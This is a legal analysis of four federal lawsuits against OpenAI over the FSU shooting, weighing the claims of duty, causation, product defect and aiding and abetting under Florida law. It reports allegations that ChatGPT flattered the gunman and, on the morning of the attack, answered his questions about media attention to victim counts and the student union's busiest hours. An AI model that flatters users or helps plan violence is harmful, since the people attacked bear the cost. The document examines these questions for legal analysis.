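The known facts of the attack support Brown on the practical side. Ikner could get guns at home, attended the university, and could have looked up how a common shotgun works in a minute or two. The shotgun did not fire, and the gunman shot his victims with the handgun, so ChatGPT's 11:54 answer, which has had more attention than almost any other, did not help him wound anyone. The answer about the student union could have mattered more, because the gunman arrived at around 11 a.m., waited, and attacked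 during the hours ChatGPT had given. But the timing would look the same if he had relied on his own knowledge of the campus.

The plaintiffs have a better argument about Ikner's state of mind. Threat assessment specialists, who try to identify and stop people who may be planning violence, told Mother Jones that a troubled person already thinking about violence can move from idea to act much more easily with a chatbot than by browsing the web. They described dangerous cases in which a chatbot's tactical advice and flattery had sped up the planning. These are informed opinions, but they are based on other people's cases, in all of which someone intervened before any violence, and they do not establish that ChatGPT had this effect on Ikner.

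One of the specialists, who spoke anonymously, said that young mass shooters are often highly ambivalent about killing others and themselves. He said it helps to ask them what is wrong, show care and urge them to tell someone. If Ikner was ambivalent, a different reply from ChatGPT on the last morning might have mattered more than withholding any fact. His messages about God and about being seen as a bug are consistent with either ambivalence or a decision he had already made.

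The records also do not include what Ikner read elsewhere, what he said to people he knew, or how he took ChatGPT's answers, and they rarely show why he asked his questions. His own account might fill some of these gaps, but he has pleaded not guilty and may never give one. The courts will have to decide what counts as a legal cause of the deaths without knowing for certain what he would have done if ChatGPT had refused to answer.

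## The lawsuits filed in federal court over the shooting

Four women have asked the federal court in Tallahassee to hold OpenAI liable for the shooting. Tiru Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued on May 10, 2026. Three wounded students sued later: Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins on July 14, and Reese Gourley on August 26. All four rely on the chat records and allege that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots". They differ in whom they sue and in what they allege went wrong at OpenAI.

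### The Chabba family's suit

Waagmeester (2026) reported in *Alleged FSU shooter was ‘co-conspiring’ with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges* that Joshi's lawyers presented the case outside the courthouse on May 11. The 76-page complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, names Ikner and eleven OpenAI companies. They include the nonprofit foundation that oversees the group and Aestas Management Company, which the complaint calls a shell company. OpenAI allegedly created Aestas in 2023 so that employees and other shareholders could sell $495 million of shares.

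A company for share sales has no obvious connection to Ikner's conversations. Plaintiffs often name every company in a group at the start, because outsiders cannot tell which one did the work, and drop some of them later. But the complaint mostly treats the eleven defendants as one, and federal judges in Florida often make plaintiffs rewrite complaints that do not specify what each defendant did.

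The Joshi complaint does not name Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, as a defendant, but it alleges that Microsoft pressed OpenAI to release products faster at the expense of safety. It cites a newspaper report that the head of Microsoft's AI division yelled at an OpenAI employee on a video call. The Morales family's lawyers, who spoke of suing ChatGPT's "ownership structure", may take note that Joshi's lawyers did not sue Microsoft.

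The complaint has eight counts, or separate legal claims. One is against Ikner alone, for battery, which means deliberate and unwanted physical contact. Six are against only the OpenAI companies:

- **Negligence.** OpenAI allegedly failed to take reasonable care in building and distributing ChatGPT.
- **Gross negligence.** In Florida this means carelessness so extreme that it amounts to conscious disregard for other people's lives or safety.
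- **Defective design.** This is a claim of strict product liability, so Joshi would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless.
- **Negligent design.** The complaint files this under strict liability too, which is odd, because the claim is that OpenAI was careless.
- **Failure to warn.** OpenAI allegedly knew that ChatGPT could reinforce a dangerous user's beliefs and did not tell the public.
- **Negligent entrustment.** People usually bring this claim against someone who lent a car to a drunk friend. Joshi argues that OpenAI could have cut off Ikner's access and should have known he was dangerous.

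The last count, wrongful death, is against all twelve defendants. It depends on the other counts because Florida's Wrongful Death Act lets survivors recover damages only if the defendant did something wrong.

Joshi bases the duty of care partly on OpenAI's mission statement. She argues that by promising to develop AI for the benefit of all humanity, the company voluntarily took on a duty to protect the public from criminals who use its product. The argument is ambitious because a mission statement is not normally a promise to anyone in particular.

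Parts of the complaint seem written for another case. The failure-to-warn count alleges that ChatGPT could produce authoritative-looking material about real people and feed a user's fixation on "identifiable individuals". That allegation would fit a stalking case, but the grand jury found that Ikner chose his victims at random. The entrustment count refers to restoring a user's access, although no one has reported that OpenAI ever suspended Ikner's account. These problems are unlikely to decide the case because courts usually let plaintiffs fix them.

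### "Connect the dots"

The main factual allegation in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* is that Ikner's conversations, taken together, showed that he was about to hurt people. Joshi's lawyers allege that ChatGPT either "failed to connect the dots" or had never been properly designed to recognize the threat. The first accusation means that OpenAI had a way of detecting people like Ikner that did not work, and the second that it had no such way. The lawyers could not know which was true, and federal rules let a plaintiff allege both.

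The complaint cites as an example Ikner's questions about whether a suicide would make the news, which ChatGPT answered without relating them to what he had told it about his loneliness. It criticizes the answers about guns, publicity and the student union for the same reason.

The complaint lists more than a dozen safety measures. Three of them together would come close to the safeguard Joshi says ChatGPT should have had, an alert to a human when the police might need to investigate. The first is a lasting memory that indexes each user's subjects, behavior and mood. The second is software that assesses a user's intent instead of looking for particular words. The third is a checkpoint where a human moderator takes over a worrying conversation and decides whether to call the police.

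In Ikner's case, the memory would have held his suicidal remarks, his questions about Timothy McVeigh and the fact that he went to FSU. The software would then have had to connect these to his question about the student union's busiest hours. If it had raised the alarm at 9:27 on the morning of the shooting, when he asked how many victims it takes to attract the media, a moderator would have had time to call the campus police, though there would have been only two and a half hours to find him.

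The complaint calls these measures feasible and cost-effective. It does not estimate how many harmless users they would flag, or discuss how a permanent index of everyone's moods would affect privacy. A court comparing ChatGPT with a safer design would have to consider both.

OpenAI was already using some of the other measures on the list. The complaint asks for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. OpenAI had used this method on ChatGPT since its release in 2022. Joshi could still argue that the company rewarded the wrong answers, which is close to the students' argument.

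### The complaints by Mall and Askins

The national personal injury firm Morgan & Morgan represents both Mall and Askins. *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) and *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* are each 53 pages long and bring the same seven counts in the same words, apart from the plaintiff's name. The complaints contain very little about the women. According to her complaint, Askins was on or near the campus when a bullet struck her.

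The students sued six OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, but not Ikner. The complaints do not explain why, but it is probably because both women are citizens of Florida, as he is, and could not have sued in federal court if they had named him. If the Morales family prefers federal court, it could also sue OpenAI without Ikner.

The students also dropped the wrongful death count, since they survived. They kept the claims of defective and negligent design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment. Gross negligence is no longer a separate count, but they allege it within several of the others. They added a second failure-to-warn claim, based on negligence, as well as claims of negligent undertaking and of aiding and abetting, neither of which Joshi brought as a separate count.

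**Negligent undertaking** applies to people who take on a protective task they could have left alone. A passer-by has no duty to direct traffic around an accident, but if he does and carelessly waves a car into the path of a truck, he may be liable. Joshi based a version of this argument on OpenAI's mission. Askins also bases it on the company's practice of monitoring conversations and choosing which ones to report to the police. This is a firmer basis because a court can examine how well OpenAI did a specific job.

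To show that OpenAI had people reviewing conversations, the complaint quotes the company's own description of the process. When OpenAI detects users who are planning to harm others, a small team reads their conversations. The team can ban accounts and may refer an imminent threat to the police. The students therefore allege that an existing system should have caught Ikner and did not, while Joshi mostly alleges that OpenAI should have built such a system. Morgan & Morgan's *New lawsuit against ChatGPT over FSU shooting seeks punitive damages* also says that OpenAI allegedly designed ChatGPT to escalate such conversations and that it did not escalate Ikner's.

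However, OpenAI published that description in August 2025, four months after the shooting, and the complaint does not show that the same system was running in April. The students also do not know whether anyone at OpenAI saw Ikner's messages, so they allege that the company either failed to escalate his conversations or escalated them but did not tell the authorities. OpenAI's internal records should settle this, but the plaintiffs will probably not get them unless a suit survives the motion to dismiss.

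OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* treats this as an admission. The statement may well help the plaintiffs, but OpenAI was describing single conversations that grow long, and the 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT were spread over many conversations. OpenAI said it was still researching how to make its safeguards work across separate conversations.

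**Aiding and abetting** is the most aggressive claim in any of the complaints that have been published in full. It requires knowledge of the wrong, so the students allege that OpenAI had "actual knowledge" of Ikner's intention from his messages, or deliberately avoided finding out. This is hard to reconcile with their other allegation that ChatGPT missed the danger. They may plead both, but they do not identify any employee who read the messages, and storing messages is not obviously the same as knowing what they mean. Joshi's lawyers similarly wrote that ChatGPT's discussions with Ikner amounted to "co-conspiring", but they did not bring a conspiracy claim.

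The students also allege that OpenAI staff met in the summer of 2025 to discuss roughly ten users who had talked to ChatGPT about extreme violence or mass shootings, and that senior leaders decided against reporting most of them to the police. One of the users later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Askins concedes that the meeting took place after she was shot, but argues that it shows OpenAI's attitude to potential victims. A jury might accept that, though the meeting cannot show what the company knew about Ikner in April.

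### Flattery, memory and other design choices

Product liability is about how a company made its product, so the students try to show that OpenAI chose the traits they object to. Their complaints describe sycophancy, personality, memory and the escalation of conversations as design features that OpenAI's engineers can adjust.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear. The students say it is a by-product of training, in which the model learns to agree because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Joshi lists the same training method as a safeguard. The two claims are compatible because the method encourages whatever the raters reward.

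Their best evidence comes from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later admitted that it had released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, and said this was the wrong decision. Joshi, Askins and Mall all rely on the episode. It supports their claim that OpenAI can control how much its models flatter users, and it shows that the company overrode a warning.

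But the GPT-4o update came out on April 25, eight days after the shooting, so Ikner's messages cannot have gone to that version. *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* states that OpenAI released GPT-4o itself despite the testers' concerns, but the company's admission was about the update. The plaintiffs will need other evidence that the earlier version was too agreeable. Joshi alleges that people inside OpenAI warned of this in 2024, but she does not identify them in her complaint.

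Some of the students' other evidence is weaker. To show that OpenAI gives its chatbots personalities, they cite a study that sorted language models into Myers-Briggs personality types and found ChatGPT-3.5 to be an extravert. That model is older, and the result is little evidence of how OpenAI designed it.

Sycophancy also explains some of Ikner's conversations better than others. It fits the months in which ChatGPT allegedly praised him and the supportive reply about his mental health a few days before the attack, but not the answer about the student union's hours, because Ikner had expressed no opinion for ChatGPT to agree with. For that answer, the plaintiffs need to identify a different defect, such as ChatGPT's failure to connect a harmless-looking question to everything before it.

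The Joshi complaint calls for a memory feature that would track signs of risk over time, though it notes that ChatGPT could already recall Ikner's conversion to Christianity. The students focus more on the memory ChatGPT already had. They say OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT more personal and engaging, but failed to make it work safely over longer interactions. Their argument is probably better, because it is easier to criticize a company for not using information it had than for not collecting more.

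Joshi has a similar problem with her evidence on safety testing. She alleges that OpenAI cut testing from months to days, released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, and gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, less time than before to examine o3 and o4-mini. All three models came out in the month of the shooting, but o3 and o4-mini were released only the day before it, and GPT-4.1 was not available in ChatGPT until May. A jury could treat hasty testing of those models as evidence of the company's habits, but that testing cannot have affected most of what Ikner read. Neither Joshi nor the students say outright which model he used. It was probably GPT-4o, the default at the time, and OpenAI's records would show for certain.

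### The claims against Sam Altman

Altman is a defendant in four of the students' seven counts: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, negligent entrustment and negligent undertaking. An executive is not liable merely for running a company that does harm, so the students allege that Altman personally directed or approved decisions about ChatGPT's design and release.

Much of the plaintiffs' case against Altman concerns events before GPT-4o existed. They allege that in 2023 he told another executive that, according to OpenAI's general counsel, the GPT-4 Turbo model did not need safety approval. They say the general counsel then said he was confused about how Altman had got that impression. They also quote Helen Toner, a former board member, who said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The board dismissed him in November 2023, and the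 company took him back five days later.

The complaint gives two reasons for Altman's dismissal. According to one paragraph, the board removed him because he had tried to undermine ChatGPT's safety features. According to another, a few paragraphs later, the board cited a lack of candor, which was its public explanation. That explanation is damaging, but it is not a finding that he made ChatGPT less safe.

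The students allege only "upon information and belief" that Altman overruled safety concerns to speed up releases. Lawyers use this phrase when they think something is true but do not yet have the evidence. The students also cite the resignation in May 2024 of Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under human control and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike criticized the company's leadership generally. The claims against the companies do not depend on Altman, so the students could still win if he were no longer a defendant.

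### Gourley's complaint

Gourley is an FSU student from Pennsylvania. According to WFSU's *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (2026), her 71-page complaint says the gunman chased her down and shot her, leaving her with life-threatening injuries. Her lawyers are from another firm, Fasig Brooks, but they seem to have based her complaint on Morgan & Morgan's. The passage WFSU quotes about connecting the dots matches one in Askins's complaint, including a stray repetition of "ChatGPT", except that it uses "the Shooter" instead of Ikner's name. Both complaints open with the same remark by Florida's attorney general about charging ChatGPT with murder.

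WFSU describes the suit as accusing OpenAI of negligence and sycophancy. Sycophancy helps explain why ChatGPT was allegedly unsafe, but it is not a legal claim in itself. The three earlier complaints had already raised it.

Gourley's suit is more distinctive in its focus on the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. She alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to beat Google to market by a day, WTXL reported. Her complaint quotes an OpenAI employee who said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. She also alleges that members of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests new models for dangerous abilities, admitted that this was not the best way to do it.

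These allegations are more relevant than Joshi's because they concern the model that Ikner probably used. But OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times in the eleven months between its release and the shooting. The preparedness team also looked mainly for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. A few more weeks of that work might not have revealed how ChatGPT would respond to a suicidal student who asked about school shootings and then about the safety on a shotgun.

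Gourley named eleven OpenAI companies, the same number as Joshi, and WTXL lists no other defendants. As a Pennsylvanian, she could probably have sued Ikner in federal court too, so if she left him out, her reason was different from the one that seems to have constrained Mall and Askins.

### What the plaintiffs want

| Plaintiff | Filed | Defendants | Counts | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandana Joshi, for Tiru Chabba's estate and family | May 10, 2026 | Eleven OpenAI companies and Phoenix Ikner | Eight: negligence, gross negligence, defective design, negligent design, failure to warn, negligent entrustment, battery (Ikner only), wrongful death | Compensation and costs; punitive damages for gross negligence |
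| Elizabeth Mall | July 14, 2026 | Six OpenAI companies and Sam Altman | Seven: negligent design, defective design, failure to warn (strict liability), failure to warn (negligence), negligent entrustment, negligent undertaking, aiding and abetting | Compensation and costs; punitive damages from the companies |
| Madison Askins | July 14, 2026 | Same as Mall | Same as Mall | Same as Mall |
| Reese Gourley | August 26, 2026 | Eleven OpenAI companies | Negligence; news reports do not give the full list | Compensation and punitive damages |

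Joshi, Mall and Askins say only that their losses exceed $75,000, the minimum for a federal case of this kind. Joshi is claiming for herself and for two children, who were ten and four when their father died. The students are claiming for their own injuries, so unlike Chabba's estate, they can seek money for their physical pain.

Joshi's complaint sought punitive damages from OpenAI over the shooting two months before Mall and Askins sued, although WTXL reported that the two students were the first plaintiffs to do so. Joshi's request is easy to miss because it is a single sentence on page 49, in the second count, gross negligence, and the other seven counts ask only for compensation and costs. The students' complaints devote a separate part to punitive damages and ask for them in every count. The students do not seek them from Altman for now, but reserve the right to do so if they find evidence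 against him.

Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater. The limit rises to four times the compensation or $2 million, whichever is greater, if the defendant acted solely out of unreasonable financial greed and its managers knew how dangerous the conduct was. There is no limit if the defendant specifically meant to harm the plaintiff, which nobody alleges of OpenAI. If a jury awarded $5 million in compensation, it could usually award up to $15 million more in punitive damages, or $20 million if the higher limit applied. The higher limit for greed may be one reason the complaints include so much about OpenAI's valuation, its race with Google and the pressure from investors.

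In a Florida state court, a plaintiff may not ask for punitive damages until a judge has seen some evidence to support them. Federal courts do not apply that rule, so all four women could ask for them at the outset. If the Morales family sues in state court, it will have to show a judge such evidence first.

### The cases so far

The four suits did not all start with the same judge. The court ends its case numbers with the judge's initials, and Joshi's has Mark Walker's. The initials on Askins's point to Robert Hinkle and those on Mall's to Allen Winsor, although those two complaints are almost identical and were filed on the same day. It would make sense for one judge to handle all four suits, and federal rules allow a court to combine cases that raise the same questions. News reports do not mention a consolidation or transfer, but courts often make these changes in short orders that journalists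 do not cover.

The federal court may also lack jurisdiction over the cases. Several of the OpenAI defendants are limited liability companies, which count as citizens of every state where any of their owners is a citizen. Askins admits she does not know who the owners are but believes none is a citizen of Florida. If one is, she would have to drop that company or take the case to a state court. Defendants have to disclose their citizenship early in a case like this, so the court may already have this information.

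OpenAI has filed a motion to dismiss, most likely in Joshi's case. According to Law360, the company argues that it could not have known Ikner's plans and had no duty to give a warning that would have prevented the shooting. Joshi seems to have replied by October, when Law360 reported a widow's answer to OpenAI's free speech defense. No hearing or ruling had been reported as of early December 2026.

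The judge could, for instance, dismiss the entrustment claim and let the design claims go ahead, or dismiss everything but allow Joshi to file a better complaint. The other judges in Tallahassee would read his decision but would not have to follow it. A ruling by the federal appeals court in Atlanta would bind all of them. If Joshi loses completely, she can appeal at once, whereas OpenAI would normally have to wait until the end of the case. An appeal is unlikely to finish before April 2027, when the Morales family's time to sue OpenAI runs out.

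## The legal dispute: duty, causation, product defect and free speech

OpenAI's motion to dismiss raises at least three issues: what the company could have known, whether it had a duty to warn anyone and, judging by the widow's reply that Law360 reported in October, free speech under the First Amendment. That reply suggests that the motion concerns Joshi's suit. So does Law360's summary, which mentions OpenAI and its affiliates but not Sam Altman, whom Mall and Askins also sued.

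A court may also have to decide several questions beyond those three issues, such as whether ChatGPT's answers caused the deaths and whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI's public statements, its filings in other suits and earlier court decisions give a fair idea of how the company would argue these questions.

MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a California court to send the suits over that shooting to Canada, where the witnesses are. OpenAI can't make the same argument in the Morales case, because the shooting took place in Tallahassee, where the court is. The judge will therefore probably have to rule on the substance of the claims.

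A hypothetical example illustrates where the two sides disagree. Anna's only question to ChatGPT is when the student union is busiest. Ben asks the same question after asking, in the same conversation, what happens to mass shooters and how many victims it takes to make the national news. ChatGPT tells both of them that the union is busiest at weekday lunchtimes. Neither mentions a plan to ChatGPT, and each later attacks the union at noon. Ben's case resembles the one against OpenAI if Ikner asked his questions in a single conversation, which the published accounts do not establish.

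### Duty of care

A Florida judge would start with *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation*, a 1992 decision of the state's Supreme Court. Thomas McCain was injured when the blade of his trench-digging machine hit an underground power cable where a power company employee had marked the ground as safe. The court held that a company owes a duty of care when its conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk", a general threat of harm to other people. The company need not have foreseen the particular accident. The court called duty a minimal requirement for bringing a case and left the details of the accident to the later question of proximate cause.

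This test favors the plaintiffs. *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* alleges that OpenAI owed a duty to its users and to "any other foreseeable persons". Under *McCain*, Joshi would not have to show that OpenAI could foresee an attack at FSU, only that it could foresee that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, some of them violent, would sometimes help one of them hurt somebody. OpenAI can hardly deny that it foresaw this. It has said that it trains its models to refuse requests that could "meaningfully enable violence", according to The Star's *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court* (2026), and it would have no reason to do so if the risk were unforeseeable.

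OpenAI's best answer is an older rule that people generally have no duty to control strangers or to protect others from them. A man who overhears someone planning a robbery, for example, has no legal duty to stop it or warn the victim. The main exception is for special relationships, such as those between a prison and its inmates or a school and its pupils.

The most famous example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police briefly detained Poddar, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take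 reasonable steps to protect that person.

*Tarasoff* helps the FSU plaintiffs less than it may seem to. Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court found no duty to warn after a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighborhood and then did so. According to the grand jury, the FSU gunman also chose his victims at random. A Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff* at all in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), where a psychiatrist's patient had shot a man. It reasoned partly that psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence. It would be strange for OpenAI to owe strangers more than a psychiatrist does, and a 2019 Florida law requires psychiatrists to report a patient's threat to the police only if it is specific and made against an identified or readily available person. No such threat has appeared in the published chat records.

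Much therefore depends on whether the judge sees the case as being about what OpenAI did or what it failed to do. The general rule protects OpenAI if it merely failed to stop Ikner, but if ChatGPT's answers were OpenAI's own conduct and made an attack more likely, *McCain* applies and Joshi needs no special relationship.

Her lawyers could cite *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), in which a store sold a rifle to a drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. Florida's Supreme Court held that a seller that supplies a gun to someone it knows is drunk may be liable to the person the buyer shoots. The store's fault was arming the buyer, more than failing to control him. But ChatGPT gave Ikner information, not a gun, and he already had the guns. A clerk can also see that a customer is drunk, while it is disputed whether anyone at OpenAI could see anything wrong with Ikner.

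The students also claim negligent undertaking, which Florida courts take seriously. In *Clay Electric Cooperative v. Johnson* (2003), the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit against a company that had agreed to maintain streetlights, after a truck killed a boy walking to his school bus near one that was out. But besides showing that the defendant did a protective job badly, a plaintiff must usually show that the bad work increased the danger or that someone relied on the defendant to do the job. FSU did not rely on OpenAI to report dangerous users when deciding how to guard its student union.

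In the Anna and Ben example, OpenAI would owe the same duty to both users' victims under *McCain*, because the duty comes from offering ChatGPT to the public. Anna's victims would still lose, because answering her question was not careless. Under *Tarasoff*, the duty would depend on what each user had revealed, and Anna revealed nothing. Ben revealed an alarming interest but threatened no one, so even a therapist might have had no duty to report him.

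The plaintiffs have a reasonable chance of showing that OpenAI had a duty to design ChatGPT with care. A duty to call the police has much less support in Florida law. That may be why OpenAI's motion, as Law360 summarizes it, focuses on warnings.

### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI argues that it could not have known of the plan. Ikner typed his questions into OpenAI's system and the system answered them, so in one sense the company had all the information. But there is no public evidence that any employee read the exchanges before the shooting.

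The law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, but ChatGPT is not an employee. In an insurer's suit that accused ChatGPT of practicing law, OpenAI told a federal court in Chicago that "ChatGPT is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). OpenAI could similarly argue that ChatGPT knew nothing about Ikner, and that the company did not learn what his messages said just because its software processed them.

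The comparison is slightly too favorable to OpenAI. A sorting machine reads only the address, while ChatGPT must process a message's content to answer it. ChatGPT also warned Ikner that loading pistol ammunition into a shotgun could be dangerous, so it could perhaps have recognized the danger to other people as well. But this argument concerns what OpenAI could have built or found out, rather than what it knew.

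The difference does not matter for most of the claims. Negligence covers what a careful company should have known, and *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* alleges that OpenAI "should have realized" where Ikner's questions would lead. To rule on that allegation, a judge or jury must decide how hard OpenAI should have looked, but not whether software can know things.

OpenAI can reply that it has too many users to investigate everyone who asks about school shootings. That is a good answer for a single question, but a weaker one for a conversation like Ben's.

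The students' claim of aiding and abetting is different because it requires knowledge. Madison Askins's complaint describes ChatGPT as having "actively assisted and encouraged" the shooting. The obstacle to her claim is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul accused Twitter and other companies of helping the group by letting it use their services. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because, although the companies knew in general that terrorists used their services, they had not knowingly given substantial help to that attack. The case concerned a federal anti-terrorism law, so it does not control a claim under Florida law, but the justices drew on the same long-established principles of aiding and abetting that a Florida judge would use.

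Askins could argue that ChatGPT gave Ikner more help than Twitter gave the Islamic State, because it wrote its answers for him while Twitter provided the same service to everyone. But that does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew what the help was for. Askins alleges in the alternative that OpenAI deliberately avoided knowing. Courts generally accept deliberate avoidance in place of knowledge only if the defendant already suspected the truth and took steps not to confirm it, so merely failing to read 13,000 messages would not be enough.

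An employee who read Anna's conversation would have learned that someone wanted to know when a building was busy, while one who read Ben's would probably have been worried. So OpenAI might be negligent for having no system that brought Ben's messages to a person's attention, but it would be hard to call the company his accomplice until a person had seen them.

### Causation

A plaintiff must prove both factual and proximate cause. Factual cause means the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Proximate cause means the connection between the two is close and foreseeable enough for the defendant to be liable. The complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* alleges in some places that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in the shooting and in others that Ikner's use of it was "the direct and proximate cause". The first allegation is easier to defend because it allows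 for other causes, including Ikner himself and the guns.

OpenAI is likely to argue first that Ikner's deliberate crime, rather than any earlier mistake by the company, legally caused the harm. Under Florida law, this defense works only if the crime was unforeseeable. In *Holley v. Mt. Zion Terrace Apartments* (1980), an intruder raped and murdered a tenant whose landlord had allegedly failed to provide proper security. A Florida appeals court let a jury decide whether the landlord was liable, because the purpose of security is to guard against such crimes. Joshi can argue that safeguards against violent users have the same purpose.

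OpenAI can find better precedents among cases about entertainment. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a federal court in Miami dismissed a suit by a teenager who had killed an elderly neighbor and blamed television violence. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected claims against the makers of video games, a film and websites after a 14-year-old killed three students at a school in Kentucky. The court held that his reaction to the material was too unusual for the companies to have foreseen. But those companies sent the same material to everyone and heard nothing back from the boys. ChatGPT received Ikner's messages and responded to them, which makes harm easier to foresee.

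The case also raises the question of whether providing facts available on any website can cause a shooting. OpenAI and Brown have both stressed that the answers were available elsewhere. In a suit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, OpenAI went further, telling the court that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI cited his suicidal thoughts in the years before he used the chatbot and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

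OpenAI cannot repeat all of this in Florida, since Joshi counts only two hotline referrals. But the argument that the information was available elsewhere is strong. If the shooter would have found the same facts without ChatGPT, its answers made no difference to the deaths. Showing that he could have found them is not quite enough, since people do not look up everything they could, but the plaintiffs have the difficult task of proving what he would have done.

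Florida has a strict standard for proving causation. In *Gooding v. University Hospital* (1984), the family of a man who died of a burst artery sued the hospital for treating him too slowly. The state's Supreme Court ruled against them because they could not show that prompt treatment would more likely than not have saved him. By the same logic, Joshi would have to show that a refusal or a kind word from ChatGPT would probably have changed the gunman's mind, not just that it might have.

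ChatGPT's answer about the student union illustrates the problem. According to *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, ChatGPT said that students gathered there at lunchtime for meals, socializing and events, and that Friday evenings were also lively because of the "Friday Nights at the Union" program. The answer resembles information written for prospective students, and Ikner may have already known most of it.

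The plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI should have alerted someone, a theory that does not depend on the value of the facts. The availability of the information elsewhere is no defense to this claim, because looking up the same facts on a website would not have produced a conversation that someone could read and report to the police. But the plaintiffs would have to prove a longer chain of events. OpenAI's software would have had to flag the conversation, an employee would have had to read it in time, and the police would have had to find Ikner and have grounds to stop him.

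Ben's victims might win where Anna's would not, and the reason must be that Ben's earlier questions made an attack foreseeable and gave OpenAI a reason to refuse or to alert someone. The value of the information cannot explain the difference, because ChatGPT's answer was as useful to Anna as it was to Ben. The plaintiffs would therefore do better to focus on ChatGPT's failure to act on the whole conversation than on its answer about the student union's hours.

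Under *McCain*, the jury decides proximate cause unless the facts allow only one reasonable conclusion, so OpenAI is less likely to win early on this point than on duty or free speech. Florida juries normally divide responsibility by percentage, and each defendant pays only its own share. But in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), which concerned a man shot in a store's parking lot, the state's Supreme Court held that a negligent defendant could not reduce its share by blaming the person who committed the crime. In 2023 the legislature changed this rule for owners and managers of property, but not for companies like OpenAI. If the *Merrill Crossings* rule applies, a jury that found OpenAI even slightly responsible could not assign most of the damages to Ikner.

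### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* notes that courts developed it for physical goods, whereas ChatGPT's output varies with every interaction.

*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* gives many reasons to treat ChatGPT as a product. OpenAI calls it one on its website, sells it to the mass market, and offers it as a downloadable app with an icon that people tap and swipe. The complaint adds that the copies are uniform and that OpenAI does not customize them. This last point could weaken the argument because ChatGPT's conversations differ between users, and the complaint elsewhere blames it for flattering Ikner personally and "bonding" with him over video games.

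OpenAI would probably argue that the plaintiffs object to words, and that words are not products. The case usually cited for this is *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court in California held that the book's paper and binding were a product but its ideas were not. The court suggested that software might be different if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

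In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to AI characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled that the app was a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it. The distinction is sensible in principle, because a defect such as failing to check a child's age has nothing to do with any particular sentence in the app.

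The distinction between an app's features and its expression is harder to apply to the FSU cases. ChatGPT's memory, its tendency to offer more help and its lack of an alarm look like features, while its forecast of media coverage looks like expression. According to the complaint, OpenAI should have made ChatGPT better at detecting dangerous intentions. That ability would be a feature, but its main effect would be to change what ChatGPT says, so a judge could reasonably classify it either way.

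If ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs must show that its design was defective. Florida has two tests for this, and Joshi says that ChatGPT fails both. A design is defective under the first if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under the second if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The Florida Supreme Court held in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), an asbestos case, that a plaintiff need not prove that a safer alternative was available. Evidence of one still helps, especially under the second test.

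Joshi's lawyers propose several changes besides the memory and human checkpoints they say OpenAI should have had. One is a filter that scans ChatGPT's answers for violent content before the user sees them. Another is a standing instruction to the model, such as the complaint's suggested ban on explaining how to shoot someone in the head. These measures might have blocked the alleged answers about lethal wounds, but neither would have blocked the answer about the student union, which contained nothing violent.

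The relevant safeguard for that answer is software that assesses a user's intentions from the whole conversation. It would have found nothing concerning in Anna's conversation, and a chatbot that refused to tell anyone when a building is busy would be a worse product without being much safer. The software could have refused to answer Ben with little effect on other users. If it were wrong about him, he would have to look up the hours somewhere else, which is far less serious than being reported to the police by mistake. There is therefore a better case for a design that refuses than for one that reports, although a refusal would have been less likely to prevent the attack.

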